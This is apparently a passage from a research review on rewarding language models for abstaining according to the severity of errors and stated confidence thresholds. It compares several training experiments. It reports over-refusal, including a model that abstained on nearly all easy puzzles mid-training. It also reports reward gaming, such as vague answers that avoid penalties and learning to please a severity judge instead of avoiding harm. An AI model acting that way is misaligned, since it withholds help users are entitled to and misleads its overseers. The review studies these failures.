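Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy was 62.1 percent, compared with 63.0 percent under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets the gap was still 0.21, so a user who set a confidence threshold of 90 percent on an unfamiliar kind of question could get far more wrong answers than intended.

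High thresholds also require finely graded confidence. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the user needs to distinguish 95 percent confidence from 99 percent. He and colleagues trained an RLCR model whose stated confidence came only in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse to make that distinction.

### Stating the cost in the prompt

A single model could serve users for whom errors are more or less serious if it learned to follow a penalty or a required confidence stated in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this by drawing a random confidence threshold for each training question, stating it in the prompt and setting the penalty to match. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success. On mathematics, their single model's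 abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points as the stated penalty changed, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

He and colleagues blame the failure partly on standardization. They removed the division and multiplied the rewards for each question by $1/(1+L)^b$, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. High penalties therefore had a strong influence early on and less later, when they might have made training unstable. As the confidence required in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. When the researchers restored the division, the model again abstained about equally often whatever confidence the prompt required.

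The model responds to the stated confidence requirement but doesn't always meet it. When the requirement was 90 percent, its accuracy fell 9 points short on average across eight benchmarks. On obscure factual questions, its accuracy was 38 points below the requirement on average across all the levels tested, and it would have scored better by never answering.

Keeping $b$ at 1 throughout also made the model ignore the stated requirement. This setting gives the same rewards that Terven and colleagues used to train a 14-billion-parameter model. In their experiment, making the penalty depend on the stated threshold raised the average score by 0.036 compared with a fixed penalty, but the interval (−0.022 to 0.084) included zero. The small difference in reward between right and wrong answers may explain both results, though Terven and colleagues also used less training data.

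None of these experiments trained a model on ratings of real-world severity. The researchers chose the penalties by hand or drew them at random, and no penalty depended on what would happen to someone who believed the answer. The experiments show that models can learn to abstain more when the penalty for errors is larger, but they don't show whether models can learn which errors are dangerous.

A developer could use costs like those in UtilityBench to set a different penalty for each question. The highest penalties would probably have to be capped, since a penalty of 20 was enough to make Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstain on everything.

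### How severity rewards can go wrong

Refusing too much is the best-documented failure. Even when a model eventually learns to abstain selectively, it may refuse nearly everything for a while. With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97 percent of easy puzzles after 80 training steps, and stopping then would have produced a nearly useless model. After 300 steps, it abstained on only 10 percent.

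Grading mistakes can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model got 3.6 percent of questions wrong and almost none right, and it abstained on the rest. Such programs often reject a right answer because its wording differs from the reference answer. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 that exact matching had wrongly marked as errors, although they didn't choose the sample to estimate how often this happens.

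High penalties make a checker's mistakes more harmful. If a model is right 95 percent of the time but the checker rejects a fifth of its right answers, the model is marked right only 76 percent of the time. A penalty of 9 makes answering worthwhile only above 90 percent accuracy, so training teaches the model to withhold answers it should give.

A developer can also discourage needless refusals by penalizing refusals by $C$, as UtilityBench does. This is equivalent to scoring refusals at 0 and reducing the penalty for a wrong answer from $L$ to $(L-C)/(1+C)$. With $L = 9$ and $C = 2$, the reduced penalty is about 2.3.

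A model might also avoid penalties by giving answers too vague to be marked wrong. "This could have several causes, so keep an eye on it" is rarely false, but it may not help a patient who needs treatment. The training experiments don't show how often this would happen, because most of their questions have short answers that a program can check.

Even with short answers, it can be hard to decide what counts as an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) classified replies in two ways, by having a language model judge whether a reply attempted an answer and by searching its first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one of the models tested, the choice of method changed the score by 0.27 on a scale where a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 3.

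If a language model rates the severity of errors during training, the model being trained may learn to get better ratings instead of avoiding harm. For example, the judges in *ERRORQUAKE* tended to grade long answers too harshly, so training against them could teach a model to write shorter answers, whether or not those were safer. No experiment described here trained against a severity judge, so the size of this problem is unknown. Some models have difficulty even judging whether an answer is right. Terven and colleagues rejected a language model as a judge of correctness because it got only 44 of 56 test cases right.

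Shorter answers are particularly worrying in medicine, where most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions. A reward that only subtracted points for harmful recommendations would teach the model to recommend nothing. Rewarding necessary actions from a list made by physicians would correct this, but only for actions on the list. The experiments with three-valued rewards avoid the problem by using questions with a single answer, so their results provide little evidence about long medical advice.

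### Reward errors that don't slow training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by how they affect the speed at which training raises the true reward. An error is harmful if it slows that progress or leads training toward bad answers, benign if it makes little difference, and beneficial if it speeds progress up. "Harmful" here means harmful to the training process, not to the people who use the model.

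Reward errors can help because training favors answers that are already common. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, training concentrated on it and stalled. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 led the model to the best answer sooner.

Shang and colleagues also trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, a reward that gave half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward given only for following both could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

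The reward for abstaining is between those for right and wrong answers, so a model that often abstains on a subject and is rarely right might converge on abstaining before it learns the subject. A developer could therefore start training without rewarding abstention and add the reward later. Shang and colleagues didn't test this approach. A model released before the reward is added would give users more wrong answers.

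The two meanings of harm differ most for rare errors. Shang and colleagues prove that a mistaken reward for a very unlikely answer barely affects training. If a model recommends a fatal dose once in 10,000 answers, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight answers will contain that error. Misgrading this error is benign in their sense, but a million patients asking such questions would receive about 100 fatal recommendations. Even when graded correctly, such an error has little influence on training unless developers search for questions that provoke it.

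Developers usually judge a reward model (a program that learns to score answers) by how often it ranks the better of several answers first. Shang and colleagues adjusted this measure to ignore mistakes that probably wouldn't slow training. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which of 13 reward models would produce the best language model, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. Agreement with physicians would therefore be weak evidence that a severity judge is good enough to train with. The developer would also need physicians to check the trained model's answers.

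### Costs fixed in training or given at the time of use

A fixed penalty suits a product with one purpose, where a wrong answer does about the same harm to every user. It doesn't require the model to state its confidence. The separately trained models of Mohamadi and colleagues followed their penalties much better than the single model given the penalty in its prompt. They also scored higher than a model trained to state its confidence whenever wrong answers were penalized. But a hospital and a quiz website would need different models, and each model would need retraining if the harm from wrong answers changed.

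Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt would avoid this, but it isn't yet reliable. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models that had no special training for this. Telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent changed abstentions by less than 1 percentage point. Frequent abstention therefore doesn't show that a model takes the stated penalty into account. When Moon trained one model to follow stated thresholds, it stopped abstaining once the prompt included one additional line.

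The developer can instead leave error penalties out of the language model's training and have a separate program decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues trained a selector to estimate how likely an answer was to be right, and showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the user's threshold. On trivia questions, the selector showed 30.9 percent of answers, of which 14.5 percent were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's own estimates showed 20.2 percent, of which 23.0 percent were wrong. The selector scored 0.042 points per question, compared with 0.009 for the best of the four reinforcement learning methods in the study.

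With such a selector, raising the threshold can never lead to more answers, and the user can change the threshold without retraining anything. But the selector's estimates may not hold for new kinds of questions. On a second dataset, the selector of Terven and colleagues did worse than never answering. He and colleagues also found that neither applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence nor training the model to abstain was consistently better. The confidence method scored higher with their smaller model and lower with their larger one.

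For short factual questions, applying severity weights after training is usually better, provided the developer checks the model's confidence estimates on the questions users actually ask. This is harder for long advice, which has no single probability of being right. A threshold can block a dangerous recommendation, but it can't add a recommendation for a blood test that the model left out. Training with severity weights could teach the model to include it, if the reward counts omissions as errors.
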